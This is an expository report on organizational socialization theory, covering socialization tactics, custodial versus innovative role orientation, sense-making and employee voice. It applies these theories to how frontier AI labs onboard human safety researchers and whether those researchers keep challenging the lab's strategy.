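# Newcomer socialization tactics, custodial and innovative role orientation, and the onboarding of AI safety researchers

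## Joining an organization: roles, newcomers and uncertainty

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer acquires the knowledge, skills, attitudes and behaviour needed to act as a member of an organization. Managers usually call it onboarding. Researchers have studied it among police recruits, bankers, engineers, hospital staff and many others, and much of their work still draws on a theory that Van Maanen and Schein (1977) first set out in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a working paper at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The version published in 1979 distinguishes six dimensions on which organizations differ in how they handle new members, and defines socialization as the process by which someone "acquires the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role".

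*Roles*, an encyclopedia entry by van Vuuren, gives the usual definition of a role as the set of behaviours that other people expect of someone in a certain context. A role is therefore wider than a job description. A software tester's contract may list the tests to run, while her colleagues' expectations determine how long testing may delay a release, whom she tells about a bad result, and whether she speaks at planning meetings. These expectations may be unwritten, and she has to agree with her work group on which tasks to do, in what order, and how much time to spend on each.

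A newcomer is a person who has recently joined and is still learning the role. There is no agreed point at which someone stops being a newcomer. For *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, Capitano, Mishra and colleagues (2021) surveyed board members of professional associations in 35 occupations, with three to ten respondents for each. On average, newcomers took about 14 months longer to master their tasks than to understand what others expected of them or to feel accepted. Understanding the role took longer in occupations with less structured work and more freedom to make decisions, which would include most research jobs. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because they rely on the recollections of experienced observers and the two-question measure of task mastery was not very reliable (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

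### What newcomers do not know

New members are uncertain about their tasks, their colleagues and the organization itself. The standard account of how they respond is uncertainty reduction theory, which Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed in 1975 to explain conversations between strangers. It assumes that people find uncertainty unpleasant and therefore look for information. As newcomers communicate more with established members, or insiders, their uncertainty falls. According to the theory, the first months matter because newcomers then have the strongest motive to accept other people's descriptions of the organization.

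In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, a review of 256 studies, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) note the criticism that information alone does not explain why some newcomers feel accepted, or feel that they fit, and others do not. Later researchers have studied the resources a newcomer can draw on, such as a supportive supervisor or a confident temperament. In the older interactionist view, newcomers work out through their dealings with insiders both what events mean and who they themselves are in the new setting.

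In *Organizational Entry* (1979), a working paper that became the article *Surprise and Sense Making* (1980), Meryl Reis Louis gave the most detailed description of how this happens. Louis distinguishes change, contrast and surprise as three features of a move into a new organization. Change is a difference that anyone could record and know of in advance, such as a new title, salary or city. Contrast is what a particular person notices in comparison with earlier settings, so two people who make the same move will notice different things. Surprise is a gap between what someone anticipated and what happened, together with the feeling it provokes, and it can be pleasant. People can also be surprised by themselves. In one of Louis's examples, a recruit chose a job for its freedom and discovered that he did not want so much of it.

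Surprise sets off a cycle that Louis calls sense-making. The tester from the earlier example expects a serious fault to delay a release, but the release goes ahead. She looks for an explanation and may decide that the managers are reckless, that the fault was less serious than she thought, or that this customer had agreed to accept it. Based on that explanation, she chooses a response, which might be to complain or to do nothing. She also revises her picture of the company, and so her expectations about the next release.

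According to Louis, people draw their explanations from four sources: past experience of similar situations, their own personality and purposes, locally shared meanings, and other people's interpretations. Newcomers often lack the last two. An insider who does not get an expected raise probably knows whether the whole company's budget has been cut, and can check with a friend at work. A newcomer may have neither that background knowledge nor a friend to ask. Newcomers therefore rely on meanings learned elsewhere, often without realizing it, though "taking initiative" may mean one thing at university and another at work. Predictably, they mistake a temporary situation for a permanent one, or blame themselves for something that had an outside cause.

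Louis recommends more contact with insiders, through informal lunches, trained "buddies" or an early appraisal at which a superior helps the newcomer try out part of the insiders' way of interpreting events. This is a sensible way to reduce misunderstanding. But an insider who explains why the release went ahead also passes on a view of what counts as a good reason. *Organizational Entry* treats that view mainly as a source of accuracy and says little about cases where the insiders are mistaken.

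Some evidence suggests that newcomers learn practices as well as information from insiders. *Reclaiming the Social in Socialization* draws on 21 interviews with newcomers, coworkers, managers and human-resources staff in six organizations. When insiders offered newcomers more interpretation, the newcomers had more chances to test their own understanding, and they went on to reproduce the organization's existing practices. Newcomers who got little interpretation relied more on previous experience. With so few interviews, this pattern is only suggestive, and reproducing a practice is not a problem when the practice is good.

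### Other reasons why newcomers agree with their colleagues

Suppose a company hires twenty researchers, and a year later nearly all of them support its plan for a new product. At least three processes besides onboarding could have produced this agreement.

Selection affects who is available to be surveyed. Recruiters may have preferred candidates who already liked the plan, or its opponents may never have applied. Selection continues after hiring, because people leave. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that over a third of new hires left within their first year even before the pandemic. Louis describes a study by Marvin Dunnette and colleagues of college graduates at one large company. Those who resigned had significantly more unmet expectations than those who stayed, although the two groups had expected nearly the same things at the outset. A survey of the people who remain will miss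 the disappointed people who left, and asking newcomers what they expected on arrival would not have identified them.

If bonuses, promotions or the value of employees' shares depend on the product, employees have an incentive to support the plan publicly, whatever they think of it. This support should weaken in an anonymous survey or once the reward is gone.

The researchers may also simply have learned facts, such as good test results that no outsider had seen. Someone with the same evidence and no connection to the company would then reach the same conclusion.

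Socialization here means a change in how newcomers understand the purpose of their role, the questions that belong to it, and the problems a competent colleague would regard as serious. It overlaps with the other three explanations for agreement, which are selection, incentives and good evidence. Learning facts is part of socialization on any definition, and a promotion shows the whole office what the company values as well as rewarding one person. Still, the four explanations call for different remedies. A company worried about too much agreement could recruit more widely if selection were the cause, or change its bonuses if incentives were, but it would have nothing to correct if the agreement came from good evidence.

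### Safety hires

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety hires are people these companies recruit to reduce the risks of their AI systems. They may test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make models behave as their developers intend, or advise on whether a model is fit for release.

Newly hired safety researchers at AI labs are in an awkward position, because their employer's plans may be among the risks. The lab decides what to build, how fast, and when to release it, while competing with other labs. Outsiders can criticize those decisions but seldom see unreleased models or internal test results. Safety hires can often see both, and have the training to judge them. If they absorb their colleagues' sense of what is normal and stop questioning the lab's plans, the lab loses a check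 that outsiders could hardly replace. The loss would also be hard to notice, since from a distance a researcher who has examined a plan and found it sound looks much the same as one who no longer thinks to examine it.

However, disagreement is not valuable in itself, and a new safety researcher needs some socialization to be useful. Newcomers can misread the lab in the ways Louis describes, for example by taking a temporary shortage of computing power as proof that management does not care about safety. Louis also points out that newcomers tend to start on the edge of the informal networks through which information and influence travel. A safety hire who stays there may be unable to change anything, even when they are right.

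This report examines whether the way frontier labs onboard safety hires affects how much those hires continue to contest what the lab as a whole is doing. It starts from Gareth Jones's 1986 finding that newcomers who had structured onboarding tended to accept their role as they found it, while those who had unstructured onboarding tended to try to change it. The report considers whether this finding has held up and whether it applies to contesting a lab's strategy, since a person may redesign her own job without challenging the company's strategy, or challenge the strategy without redesigning her job. It also considers whether placing safety hires inside the teams that build models makes them less likely to object, and which arrangements, if any, would let them learn the work and keep their own judgment.

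### Questionnaires and correlations

Most of the evidence on socialization comes from questionnaires that newcomers fill in some months after starting work. In a typical study, *Socialization tactics* (1996), Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four months into their new jobs and again at ten months. Researchers most often measure onboarding by asking newcomers whether they agree with 30 statements devised by Jones, such as "This organization puts all newcomers through the same set of learning experiences." Other statements measure how the newcomers see their role, how satisfied they are, and whether they intend to leave. The researchers then calculate how strongly the answers correlate.

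The usual measure of how closely two quantities are related is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 they have no straight-line relation. At 1 they rise together along an exact straight line, and at −1 one falls along such a line as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. In a meta-analysis, which averages the correlations from many studies, Bauer and colleagues find *r* = .42 between newcomers' feeling that colleagues accept them and their job satisfaction, so about 18 per cent of the variation is shared. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 newcomers who feel more accepted than average will also be more satisfied than average, compared with 50 if there were no relation. The average correlation between seeking information and understanding one's role is .23, which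 makes it about 57 in 100. Between understanding one's role and quitting it is −.09, or less than 1 per cent of the variation.

Bauer and colleagues call correlations up to .09 small, those up to .26 medium, and anything higher large. This scale is more generous than Jacob Cohen's older convention, still common in psychology, which reserves "large" for .50 and above. Even when a correlation is large on either scale, many individuals go against the pattern, so a forecast about one particular safety researcher would be unreliable.

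A correlation also does not show what caused what. If newcomers who describe their onboarding as structured also tend to accept their role as given, the onboarding may have led them to do so. Or organizations with structured programmes may hire people who like structure, or people who accept their role may remember a muddled first month as orderly. Martin Hall and Megan Paul warn in *Organizational Socialization* (2020), a research summary from the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD), that the studies so far do not show that onboarding practices cause the outcomes associated with them. They add that Jones's questionnaire can mislead where a company gives everyone the same programme, because the answers will still vary.

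Self-reports are a further difficulty because when the same person describes both the onboarding and its result, their mood can affect both answers and create a spurious correlation. Of the studies that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, 40 per cent had data from someone other than the newcomer. Capitano and colleagues also criticize most studies for giving little or no reason for when they survey people. By their estimates, the average newcomer would not yet have mastered the job when answering a questionnaire at ten months.

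The people in these studies differ from safety hires in some respects. Their average age was 28, and most had a degree. About 40 per cent of the studies took place in business settings such as finance and human resources, and 12 per cent among engineers and other technology workers. Scientists were not a separate category. Many participants were in their first proper job. Louis expected the move from school to work to bring more changes and more stress than a move between employers, so a mid-career researcher with settled opinions may well be harder to shape than the graduates who supplied most of the data.

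A few researchers have run experiments, which address causation directly. In *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?*, people who joined a temporary research team at a US university were more engaged, performed better and were less likely to quit when their introduction focused on their personal identity rather than the organization's. Most employers care about these outcomes, but none of them measures willingness to challenge the employer.

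## Custodial orientation, content innovation and role innovation

A newcomer who has learned what colleagues expect still has to decide how much of it to accept. Van Maanen and Schein describe three responses, but first divide every role into three parts. The knowledge base is the stock of usual solutions to the job's problems, the strategic base is the set of working rules for choosing among those solutions, and the mission is the purpose the job serves in the organization.

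A newcomer with a custodial orientation accepts all of this as it stands. Content innovation means keeping the mission and changing the knowledge or the working rules. Role innovation means changing the mission or the boundaries of what the role covers. The software tester from the earlier example is custodial if she runs the same checks as her predecessor and reports to the same manager. She is innovating in content if she replaces the manual checks with automatic ones because they find faults sooner. She is innovating in role if she decides that a tester should also ask whether a product that works as designed could injure its users, and starts testing for that.

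The phrase "role innovation" is older than the theory. Schein (1970) applied it to professional work in *Occupational socialization in the professions*. Later researchers have used it more loosely. *Role innovation in the world of work* (1987), which follows 1,700 British managers through changes of job, defines it as "the introduction of significant new behaviours into a role". That definition would cover the automatic checks as well as the tests for injury.

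Van Maanen and Schein's definitions depend on which part of the role changes, and they give little idea of how much difference the change makes. A tester who tightens the rule for what counts as a serious fault might delay half the company's releases, but this would still be content innovation. The definitions are also relative to the role the newcomer inherited. Testing whether a product could injure someone would be role innovation at a company that makes spreadsheets but ordinary work at one that makes heart monitors. A custodial orientation is often best for everyone. For example, patients are safer when a hospital pharmacist keeps to a proven routine for checking doses.

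### Schein's conformists, rebels and creative individualists

Schein had sorted newcomers differently in 1968, in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* (MIT Sloan Management Review). His interest began with prisoners of the Communists in the Korean War. He thought he saw parallels between their indoctrination and what American companies did to new graduates, so he followed several groups of MIT business graduates into their first jobs to see whether he was right.

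This scheme classifies norms by how much the organization cares about them. Pivotal norms are those a member must accept to stay. For most businesses, Schein lists the value of getting a job done, a reasonable profit, free competition and a hierarchy of authority. Relevant norms are desirable but not a condition of membership, such as dressing suitably and living in the right neighbourhood. Peripheral norms matter less still. The same norm can belong to different classes in different places. For example, Schein thought that white shirts were pivotal in some parts of IBM and peripheral in others.

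Newcomers can reject all of an organization's norms (rebellion), accept all of them (conformity), or accept only the pivotal ones (creative individualism). Schein regards only creative individualism as a success. Rebels either lose their jobs or turn their energy against the organization's goals, and conformists stifle their own creativity until the organization becomes a sterile bureaucracy.

Schein's triad classifies newcomers by how much of an organization's culture they accept, while the later scheme classifies what they do to a particular role, so a person's place in one doesn't determine their place in the other. Someone who follows the dress code and joins the right club may completely redesign their department's accounts, while a colleague who ignores both may do an inherited job exactly as her predecessor did. The triad also has no category for someone who rejects a single pivotal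 norm and accepts the rest. For example, a manager at a tobacco company might work hard, respect the hierarchy and dress like everyone else, but believe that the company should stop selling cigarettes. She accepts too much to be a rebel, but she isn't a creative individualist either, because a creative individualist accepts all the pivotal norms, which here include selling cigarettes.

Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, placed the three types on a single line, with creative individualism at the innovative end. Conformity and rebellion stand together at the other end because rebels are too busy fighting the organization to create anything. She drew on Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews's research on scientists and engineers, in which some uncertainty combined with fairly high security allowed people to take risks. She proposed that moderate anxiety leads to creative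 individualism, while either none or a great deal leads to conformity or rebellion.

Epstein's evidence came from interviews with 13 supervisors in the engineering group of a computer firm. She did not interview the newcomers, so she could not observe whether rebels innovate, and she assumed their place on the line. That assumption is doubtful because a member who opposes the organization's main plan may have worked out a better one.

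People's responses can also change long after they have stopped being new. Many of the graduates in Schein's MIT Sloan Management Review article kept their ethical standards through the first year, even when their bosses and colleagues behaved worse. After a promotion, they were shocked to find themselves doing things they had condemned in their own bosses. One man said his standards had shifted so gradually over five years that he had hardly noticed. Schein argues that values look different to someone who now has to win the commitment of subordinates, so promoting critics can be an effective way to convert them. These recollections come from graduates of one business school, so they show that such drift occurs but not how common it is. They also suggest that a survey at ten months, like Ashforth and Saks's, could record independence that does not last.

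### Nicholson's theory of work role transitions

Nigel Nicholson's 1984 theory of work role transitions covers this kind of change in the person as well as changes to the job. A work role transition is any move into a new job, or any large change in an existing one. Nicholson described how people adjust to a transition on two dimensions. Personal development is how much people change their own habits, skills, values or sense of who they are to meet the demands of the role. Role development is how much they change the role to suit themselves. Combining a low or high level of each gives four modes of adjustment.

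| Mode | Change in oneself | Change in the role | Job in which Nicholson expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Little | Little | Familiar work, little freedom |
| Absorption | Much | Little | Unfamiliar work, little freedom |
| Determination | Little | Much | Familiar work, much freedom |
| Exploration | Much | Much | Unfamiliar work, much freedom |

The last column depends on two properties of the job, discretion and novelty. Discretion is the freedom to choose goals, methods and timing, and people can reshape a job only if it gives them some. Novelty is the degree to which the job makes existing knowledge and habits useless, and a more novel job requires its holder to learn and change more. A tester who moves to a rival company with the same tools and a detailed rule book will probably replicate her old way of working. If she moves to a start-up that builds medical robots and has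 no testing procedure, she should explore.

Nicholson added personal causes. He predicted that people with a strong desire for control would try to change the role, and that people with a strong desire for feedback would change themselves, because they watch for signs of how they are doing and adjust. Previous occupational socialization also matters, since earlier jobs have taught people how much freedom to expect and which habits to bring along. Drawing on Van Maanen and Schein, Nicholson also included how the new employer handles its recruits.

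Replication and absorption would both count as custodial in Van Maanen and Schein's terms, and determination and exploration as innovative. These labels leave out Nicholson's extra dimension, how much the newcomer changes. In the exploration mode, a newcomer reshapes the job while taking on much of the employer's outlook, so a high innovation score does not prove that the newcomer's original judgment has survived.

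### How well the theory has done

Researchers have confirmed only some of Nicholson's links. Stewart Black and Susan Ashford (1995) tested the theory on new hires and found that the job's discretion and novelty had little effect on how far people changed themselves or the job. The need for control and the need for feedback affected self-change but not job change. Nicholson had predicted that the need for feedback would affect self-change, but he expected people who want control to change the job rather than themselves.

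The findings of *Mismatches in work role transitions* (West and Rushton, 1989) were closer to Nicholson's view of control. West and Rushton studied 145 student nurses at various stages of training, using questionnaires and diaries. Student nursing allows very little discretion, yet students with a high desire for control were more likely to innovate in their role. This fits the prediction about control but seems to conflict with the prediction about discretion. Perhaps people who want control and have none are the most alert to things that need changing, or the nurses may have made small changes that needed no one's permission. Because the two studies disagree and their settings were so different, it is unclear how a desire for control affects role innovation in general.

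Another difficulty is that many newcomers have no predecessor. West, Nicholson and Rees (1987), in *Transitions into newly created jobs*, surveyed 2,304 British managers and followed 1,100 of them over time. Between 34 and 50 per cent of the managers' job moves were into posts that nobody had held before. Such a post has no inherited methods to keep or discard, so the terms replication and custodial orientation do not apply in their usual sense. The newcomer can still accept or resist what the manager and the rest of the team expect. Many safety posts at frontier labs are probably also new, because the work is recent.

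Innovation is also hard to identify. Ashforth and Saks refined the usual measure by separating attempted role innovation from actual role innovation. A tester who proposes tests for injury, and whose manager refuses, has attempted role innovation but not achieved it. A questionnaire that covers only the changes people have made will classify her as custodial, although she may be the organization's most persistent critic.

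### Speaking up

Employee voice is a separate field of research that takes its name from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which contrasts leaving an organization with complaining as responses to dissatisfaction among its members. Elizabeth Morrison, one of the field's main researchers, defines voice as voluntarily sharing ideas, concerns or opinions about work in the hope of improving how the organization or one of its units functions. People usually direct it at someone inside the organization who could act on it.

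Voice and role innovation overlap, but each can occur without the other. The tester can automate her checks without telling anyone. She can also tell the sales director that the contracts promise too much, which is voice about someone else's job and doesn't change her own.

Employees who speak up may propose improvements, which Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh (2012) called promotive voice, or warn of harm, which they called prohibitive voice. In their survey of employees at a Chinese retail company, promotive voice was most strongly linked to a sense of obligation to bring about constructive change, and prohibitive voice to psychological safety, the belief that one can speak frankly without suffering for it. This makes sense because a warning usually implies that someone, often someone senior, is making a mistake. An employer that receives plenty of suggestions from its staff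 may therefore wrongly assume that they would also warn it of problems.

Schein describes a case in which one of his graduates, working on product research, discovered that an additive approved by the US Food and Drug Administration might harm consumers. The company strongly encouraged him to forget about it. His boss said that this was the agency's problem, and that worrying about such things might push up prices and make it hard to compete.

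The graduate was doing his job, which was to find out about products, and had not tried to change his role. His boss responded by narrowing the role so that harm from an approved substance fell outside it. Schein uses the case to illustrate how companies obtain commitment. They first persuade newcomers to accept an ideal too general to argue with, such as meeting the competition, and can then treat awkward behaviour as a breach of it. Someone who learned this lesson would be less likely to look into the next additive, but a questionnaire about changes to the job would not detect this, because the formal job had stayed the same.

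Challenge to strategy means contesting what the organization as a whole is doing. It often takes the form of voice, but most voice isn't about strategy, and people can also challenge a strategy by refusing an assignment, criticizing the company in public or resigning. In Schein's groups, 73 per cent of the class of 1962, 67 per cent of the class of 1963 and 50 per cent of the class of 1964 had left their first employer. He reads this as a refusal to be socialized into organizations whose values clashed with what the school had taught. Some surely left for better pay, and the earlier classes had had more time to leave.

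### Three safety hires

Suppose a frontier lab hires three people for the team that tests new models for dangerous abilities. The team currently gives each model a fixed list of questions and passes the score to the managers who decide on release.

Ines finds that the list underestimates what the models can do because it gives them no chance to use software tools or take several steps. She designs tests in which a model works on a realistic task for hours. The managers get better information and use it in the same way as before.

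Daniel thinks the reports come too late to matter. He argues that the team should have the power to delay a release until it is satisfied with the results, and he drafts a procedure for this.

Moira runs the tests as she found them and reports on time. She also writes to the lab's leadership arguing that it should not train its next model. She thinks nobody can yet tell whether a much more capable model would behave the same way in ordinary use as in tests.

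| Newcomer | Response to the role | Voice | Challenge to strategy | Score on a role innovation scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Content innovation | Proposes an improvement | No | High |
| Daniel | Role innovation | Proposes an improvement | In part | High, if the scale counts attempts |
| Moira | Custodial | Warns of harm | Yes | Low |

Role innovation questionnaires ask, in various wordings, whether respondents have changed the procedures or purpose of their job. Ines would say yes. Daniel would say he had tried, and his score would depend on whether the lab had agreed and which version of the scale he answered. Moira could truthfully answer no to every question, and a researcher who relied on the scale would take her for the most compliant of the three.

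Schein's triad doesn't classify her any better. If building the next model is a pivotal norm at a frontier lab, as it surely is at most of them, Moira is in the same position as the tobacco manager. She would probably fall at the non-innovative end of Epstein's line, if she fits on it at all, with people who agree with everything. A voice questionnaire is more likely to identify her, especially one with items about warnings. But such questionnaires mostly cover problems in the respondent's own work unit, and someone who often complains about slow computers might score as high as she does.

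Moira is a role innovator, like Daniel, if she claims that a tester's job includes decisions about training and that later testers should also write to the leadership about them. She may instead be writing simply as an employee who has seen the results, in which case she isn't redefining the role. Her classification also depends on her employer. At a lab that hired her to advise on whether to train new models, the same letter would be routine, and she would be custodial because the role she had accepted included advising against training. A custodial newcomer can therefore challenge an employer a great deal when the role already includes doing so, as when an auditor refuses to sign false accounts.

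The scale can also mislead in the opposite direction. A fourth recruit might reorganize the testing so well that it takes half as long per model and the lab brings forward its next release. That recruit would score very high on innovation without contesting anything.

Low innovation scores may still be some evidence of how willing newcomers are to challenge strategy. Newcomers learn about the job and the company's plans from the same insiders, so a person who stops questioning the test procedure may also stop questioning the training schedule. A recruit who has won an argument about procedures may also feel readier to start a larger one. But changing one's job mainly takes some freedom in the job, while contesting a plan takes information about it, access to the people who decide and some confidence that they will not retaliate. A lab could give its researchers almost complete freedom over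 their methods and none of these. Researchers with that freedom and interesting problems may even see less reason to question the company's plans. Finding out which effect is stronger would require asking newcomers directly what they think of those plans, preferably in confidence and more than once. Questionnaires on role innovation do not cover this.

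## The six dimensions of socialization tactics

Van Maanen and Schein argued that the way people learn a role affects what they later do with it. Suppose two hospitals hire equally good pharmacists and teach them the same procedures, but one trains them as a group in a classroom and the other puts each of them at a counter beside an older colleague. According to the theory, the hospitals will end up with different kinds of pharmacist, even if neither meant to. Each of the theory's six dimensions is a pair of opposite socialization tactics, or ways of structuring newcomers' early experience. Managers may choose a tactic deliberately or keep doing what the organization has always done, and most organizations fall somewhere between the two tactics in a pair.

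The six pairs of tactics also apply to existing members. *OD Interventions that Enhance Equal Opportunity* (Jordan, 1983), a naval officer's thesis that draws heavily on the theory, describes three kinds of boundary that members cross. Functional boundaries separate departments, hierarchical boundaries separate ranks, and inclusionary boundaries separate the edge of a group from its centre, where colleagues trust one another with secrets. A software tester who becomes a manager therefore goes through socialization again, perhaps by quite different tactics than when she joined.

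### Collective or individual

An organization using collective tactics takes a group of newcomers through the same experiences together, while one using individual tactics takes newcomers one at a time. Van Maanen and Schein's examples include army basic training for collective tactics and apprenticeship for individual tactics.

Recruits trained as a group face the same problems at the same time, talk about them, and settle on a common view of what is going on. An apprentice has nobody in the same position to talk to, and so depends on the trainer. Epstein concludes that individual training produces varied newcomers when the trainers vary and very similar ones when the trainers think alike.

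Collective tactics are distinct from formal ones, though people often confuse them because a police academy uses both. A company that hires ten graduates in one week and sends them straight to work on the same project uses a collective, informal tactic. An airline that puts a single new pilot through its full simulator course uses an individual, formal one.

### Formal or informal

Formal tactics separate newcomers from regular members and give them experiences designed for learners, as in Van Maanen and Schein's example of the police academy. Informal tactics leave newcomers to learn among their new colleagues, largely by trial and error. In Epstein's account, formal training prepares people for a status and informal training for a role. An academy would therefore teach recruits to think of themselves as officers, and they would learn patrol work on the job.

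Some of what recruits learn on patrol would be hard to teach in a lecture. Jordan repeats an example in which a veteran tells a colleague that he did no police work on his shift, although he wrote some tickets and "brought in a body". A recruit could easily misunderstand that phrase, and would also need to learn why none of this counted as police work.

In formal training, newcomers learn exactly what the organization expects, so they feel little anxiety and have little reason to look for other ways of doing things. Informal training has, in Van Maanen and Schein's words, the "potential for more extreme responses", because newcomers absorb the beliefs of their particular colleagues. At LINC, Epstein's name for the engineering group she studied, 12 of the 13 supervisors discussed how structured the environment was, and all 12 called it unstructured or sink-or-swim. Epstein expected this to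 encourage invention because the established engineers valued invention. In a tax office whose staff follow rules strictly, informal training should lead newcomers to do the same.

Informal tactics can also look like serial ones, in which experienced people in the same role train newcomers. QIC-WD adds to the overlap by defining informal learning partly as working among experienced employees. The formal-informal dimension concerns whether newcomers learn apart from the regular work, and the serial-disjunctive dimension concerns who teaches them. Retired detectives who lecture at an academy provide formal, serial training. An engineer left alone with a problem that nobody in the firm has worked on gets informal, disjunctive training.

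### Sequential or random

Sequential tactics lead newcomers through a known series of steps to their target role. Van Maanen and Schein's example is medicine, where students go through medical school, an internship and a residency in that order. Tactics are random when the steps are unknown, ambiguous or constantly changing. For example, a manager who hopes to run a whole company usually has no set sequence of steps to follow.

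Newcomers on a sequential path must complete each step before the next, so a student who objects to an early step may never reach the later ones. The organization also has to keep the steps consistent, and newcomers hear much the same message throughout. On a random path, they meet people with different opinions and have no approved sequence in which they could lose their place. Epstein adds that people who aren't worrying about being in step can concentrate on their work.

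An organization can have a formal career sequence that newcomers hardly know about. LINC's career ladder ran from Engineer I through Engineer II and senior engineer to principal engineer, with two or three years' experience suggested between levels. Ten of the 12 supervisors who discussed the subject said that new engineers learned about levels and career options only by osmosis or by asking. Epstein classifies the tactic by what people know, so LINC's ladder counted as random for new engineers.

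### Fixed or variable

Newcomers know how long each stage will last under fixed tactics, as in school years, but not under variable tactics. Van Maanen and Schein regarded business careers as typically variable, since a manager may hear that a promotion is coming but not when.

The fixed versus variable dimension is easy to confuse with sequential versus random. Newcomers on a sequential path know which step comes next, and those on a fixed path know when it will come. An engineer who knows that the next post is senior engineer, but not whether it will take two years or six to get there, is on a sequential, variable path.

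Van Maanen and Schein expected variable timetables to make newcomers conform, even though they might seem to give people freedom. Newcomers who don't know when they will be promoted listen to rumours and become anxious, and the people who decide on promotions gain power over them. The safest course is to please those people. A fixed date removes much of that power, since a newcomer who argues with the boss in March will still finish probation in June. But colleagues tend to regard anyone who falls behind a fixed schedule as a failure. Epstein notes that Van Maanen and Schein don't specify how newcomers who fall behind respond.

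This was also the one prediction that failed at LINC, where the group had no fixed timetables but its engineers had a reputation for being inventive. Epstein attributes this to the parent firm's growth of over 20 per cent a year and its fast-changing industry. Not knowing when a promotion will come is probably easier to bear when there are plenty of promotions.

The 1979 chapter lists six pairs of tactics. Van Maanen had also published a companion article, *People Processing* (1978), and Epstein's list includes a seventh pair, tournament or contest. In a tournament, one failure rules a person out for good, while in a contest everyone starts each round with the same chance. Epstein expects tournaments to produce conformity because people can't risk a mistake. A law firm that promotes some associates to partner after eight years and dismisses the rest combines a fixed timetable with a tournament,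 and the two should have opposite effects on conformity.

### Serial or disjunctive

In serial socialization, newcomers are trained by experienced members who hold or have held the same kind of role. Van Maanen and Schein give the example of police departments, where rookies spend their first patrols with veteran officers. In disjunctive socialization, newcomers have no such predecessors, or no clear role exists for them to learn.

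Newcomers trained by a veteran can see their own future in that person, and they pick up the veteran's habits. This keeps an organization stable but, as Epstein warns, can make it stagnate. It can also drive a newcomer away. Jordan describes an eager and talented recruit who is carelessly assigned to a disgruntled supervisor and leaves for another job. Newcomers without predecessors have nobody to imitate, so they may invent a better way of working or flounder.

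A predecessor is only useful as a model if the newcomer could plausibly do the job in the same way. A woman who joins a department of men may have a dozen people to learn from and still find that customers resent her for bluntness they accept from her colleagues. Her training is formally serial but disjunctive in this respect.

Serial tactics look like individual ones because they often pair one veteran with one newcomer. Jordan mentions a New England bank that gave each management trainee a "big brother" for 33 weeks, to teach accounting and to show by example how to treat customers. That was individual, serial and fixed in length. But serial tactics can also be used on a group, as when a veteran sergeant trains thirty recruits at once. Mentoring is not always serial under Van Maanen and Schein's definition, though QIC-WD's looser definition of serial tactics covers any existing workers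 who help and mentor newcomers. A marketing manager who mentors a new chemist can explain the company to her, but cannot show her how a chemist there behaves.

### Investiture or divestiture

Investiture affirms the identity that newcomers arrive with, and divestiture strips it away and replaces it. Investiture is common when a company hires people for the skills and manner they already have and mainly wants to avoid interfering with them. Military academies are among Van Maanen and Schein's examples of divestiture.

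Newcomers who hear that their earlier experience is valuable can use it to judge what they find, and Epstein expects them to put forward more ideas. Divestiture makes newcomers more alike and unsure of their previous standards just as the organization offers new ones. Epstein points out that any move involves a little divestiture, since it uproots people and changes their work.

Divestiture can happen without the shouting and haircuts of boot camp, so it is easy to mistake for an informal tactic. Jordan cites an earlier classification by Schein that includes "sink-or-swim" among experiences meant to humble a newcomer. The boss assigns a vague job, gives the newcomer little authority or support, and waits. One of Epstein's supervisors used the same phrase to describe the freedom engineers had at LINC. The two experiences differ in their effect on confidence. If a new engineer works out the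 job and gets credit for it, the experience has probably affirmed her ability. If the job was impossible and her colleagues knew it, she has been through a mild form of divestiture.

### Solidarity in a cohort

A cohort is a group of newcomers who go through socialization together. Epstein expects collective tactics to produce newcomers who innovate little, because the group constrains its members. This seems to conflict with her expectation that cohorts resist the organization more than lone newcomers do, because people who train apart from the established members develop an identity and a loyalty of their own.

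Both can be true because a cohort enforces whatever view it reaches. If most members agree with the instructors, anyone who disagrees has to argue with friends as well as superiors. But when most members think the instructors are wrong, they have company, and the organization cannot easily treat the disagreement as one person's bad attitude. Lone newcomers lack that protection, and Jordan reports the view that co-optation, in which an organization admits people in order to absorb them, works best on newcomers who enter singly.

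Hardship probably strengthens the bond. In *Shared Ordeal and Induction to Work*, Lortie describes puberty rites that put a group of young people through an ordeal at the same time, which in some societies shapes their relations with each other for life. Military training is much like these rites, and recruits who suffer together may become more loyal to one another than to the army. Armies can usually accept this, because soldiers who will not let each other down tend to stay and fight.

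Resistance of this kind is often modest. Howard Becker and his colleagues found in *Boys in White* (1961) that first-year medical students, unable to learn everything their teachers assigned, came to agree on studying what they thought the teachers would examine. This defied the teachers' wishes, and a student working alone might not have dared to do it, but it left the doctor's role unchanged. A cohort can easily agree on how much work is enough, since every member benefits. It is harder for them to agree that the work itself is mistaken, because members who accept this may have to give up the career they came for.

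### The original predictions

Later researchers usually report Van Maanen and Schein's predictions in the form shown here. A dash means the list for that response includes neither tactic of the pair.

| Pair | Custodial | Content innovation | Role innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | – | Collective | Individual |
| Formal or informal | – | Formal | Informal |
| Sequential or random | Sequential | Random | Random |
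| Fixed or variable | Variable | Fixed | – |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Disjunctive | Disjunctive |
| Investiture or divestiture | Divestiture | – | Investiture |

The 1979 chapter itself is less clear-cut about the first two rows. In a passage quoted by Epstein, Van Maanen and Schein write that formal socialization is "most likely to produce custodial" outcomes, whereas the table associates it with content innovation. Epstein also reads collective tactics as non-innovative, and individual and informal tactics as able to produce innovation or not. Part of the disagreement arises because her single line has no separate place for content innovation, which could fall on either side of the middle. Both versions agree that collective and formal tactics are unlikely to produce role innovation, but anything more precise about those two tactics is uncertain.

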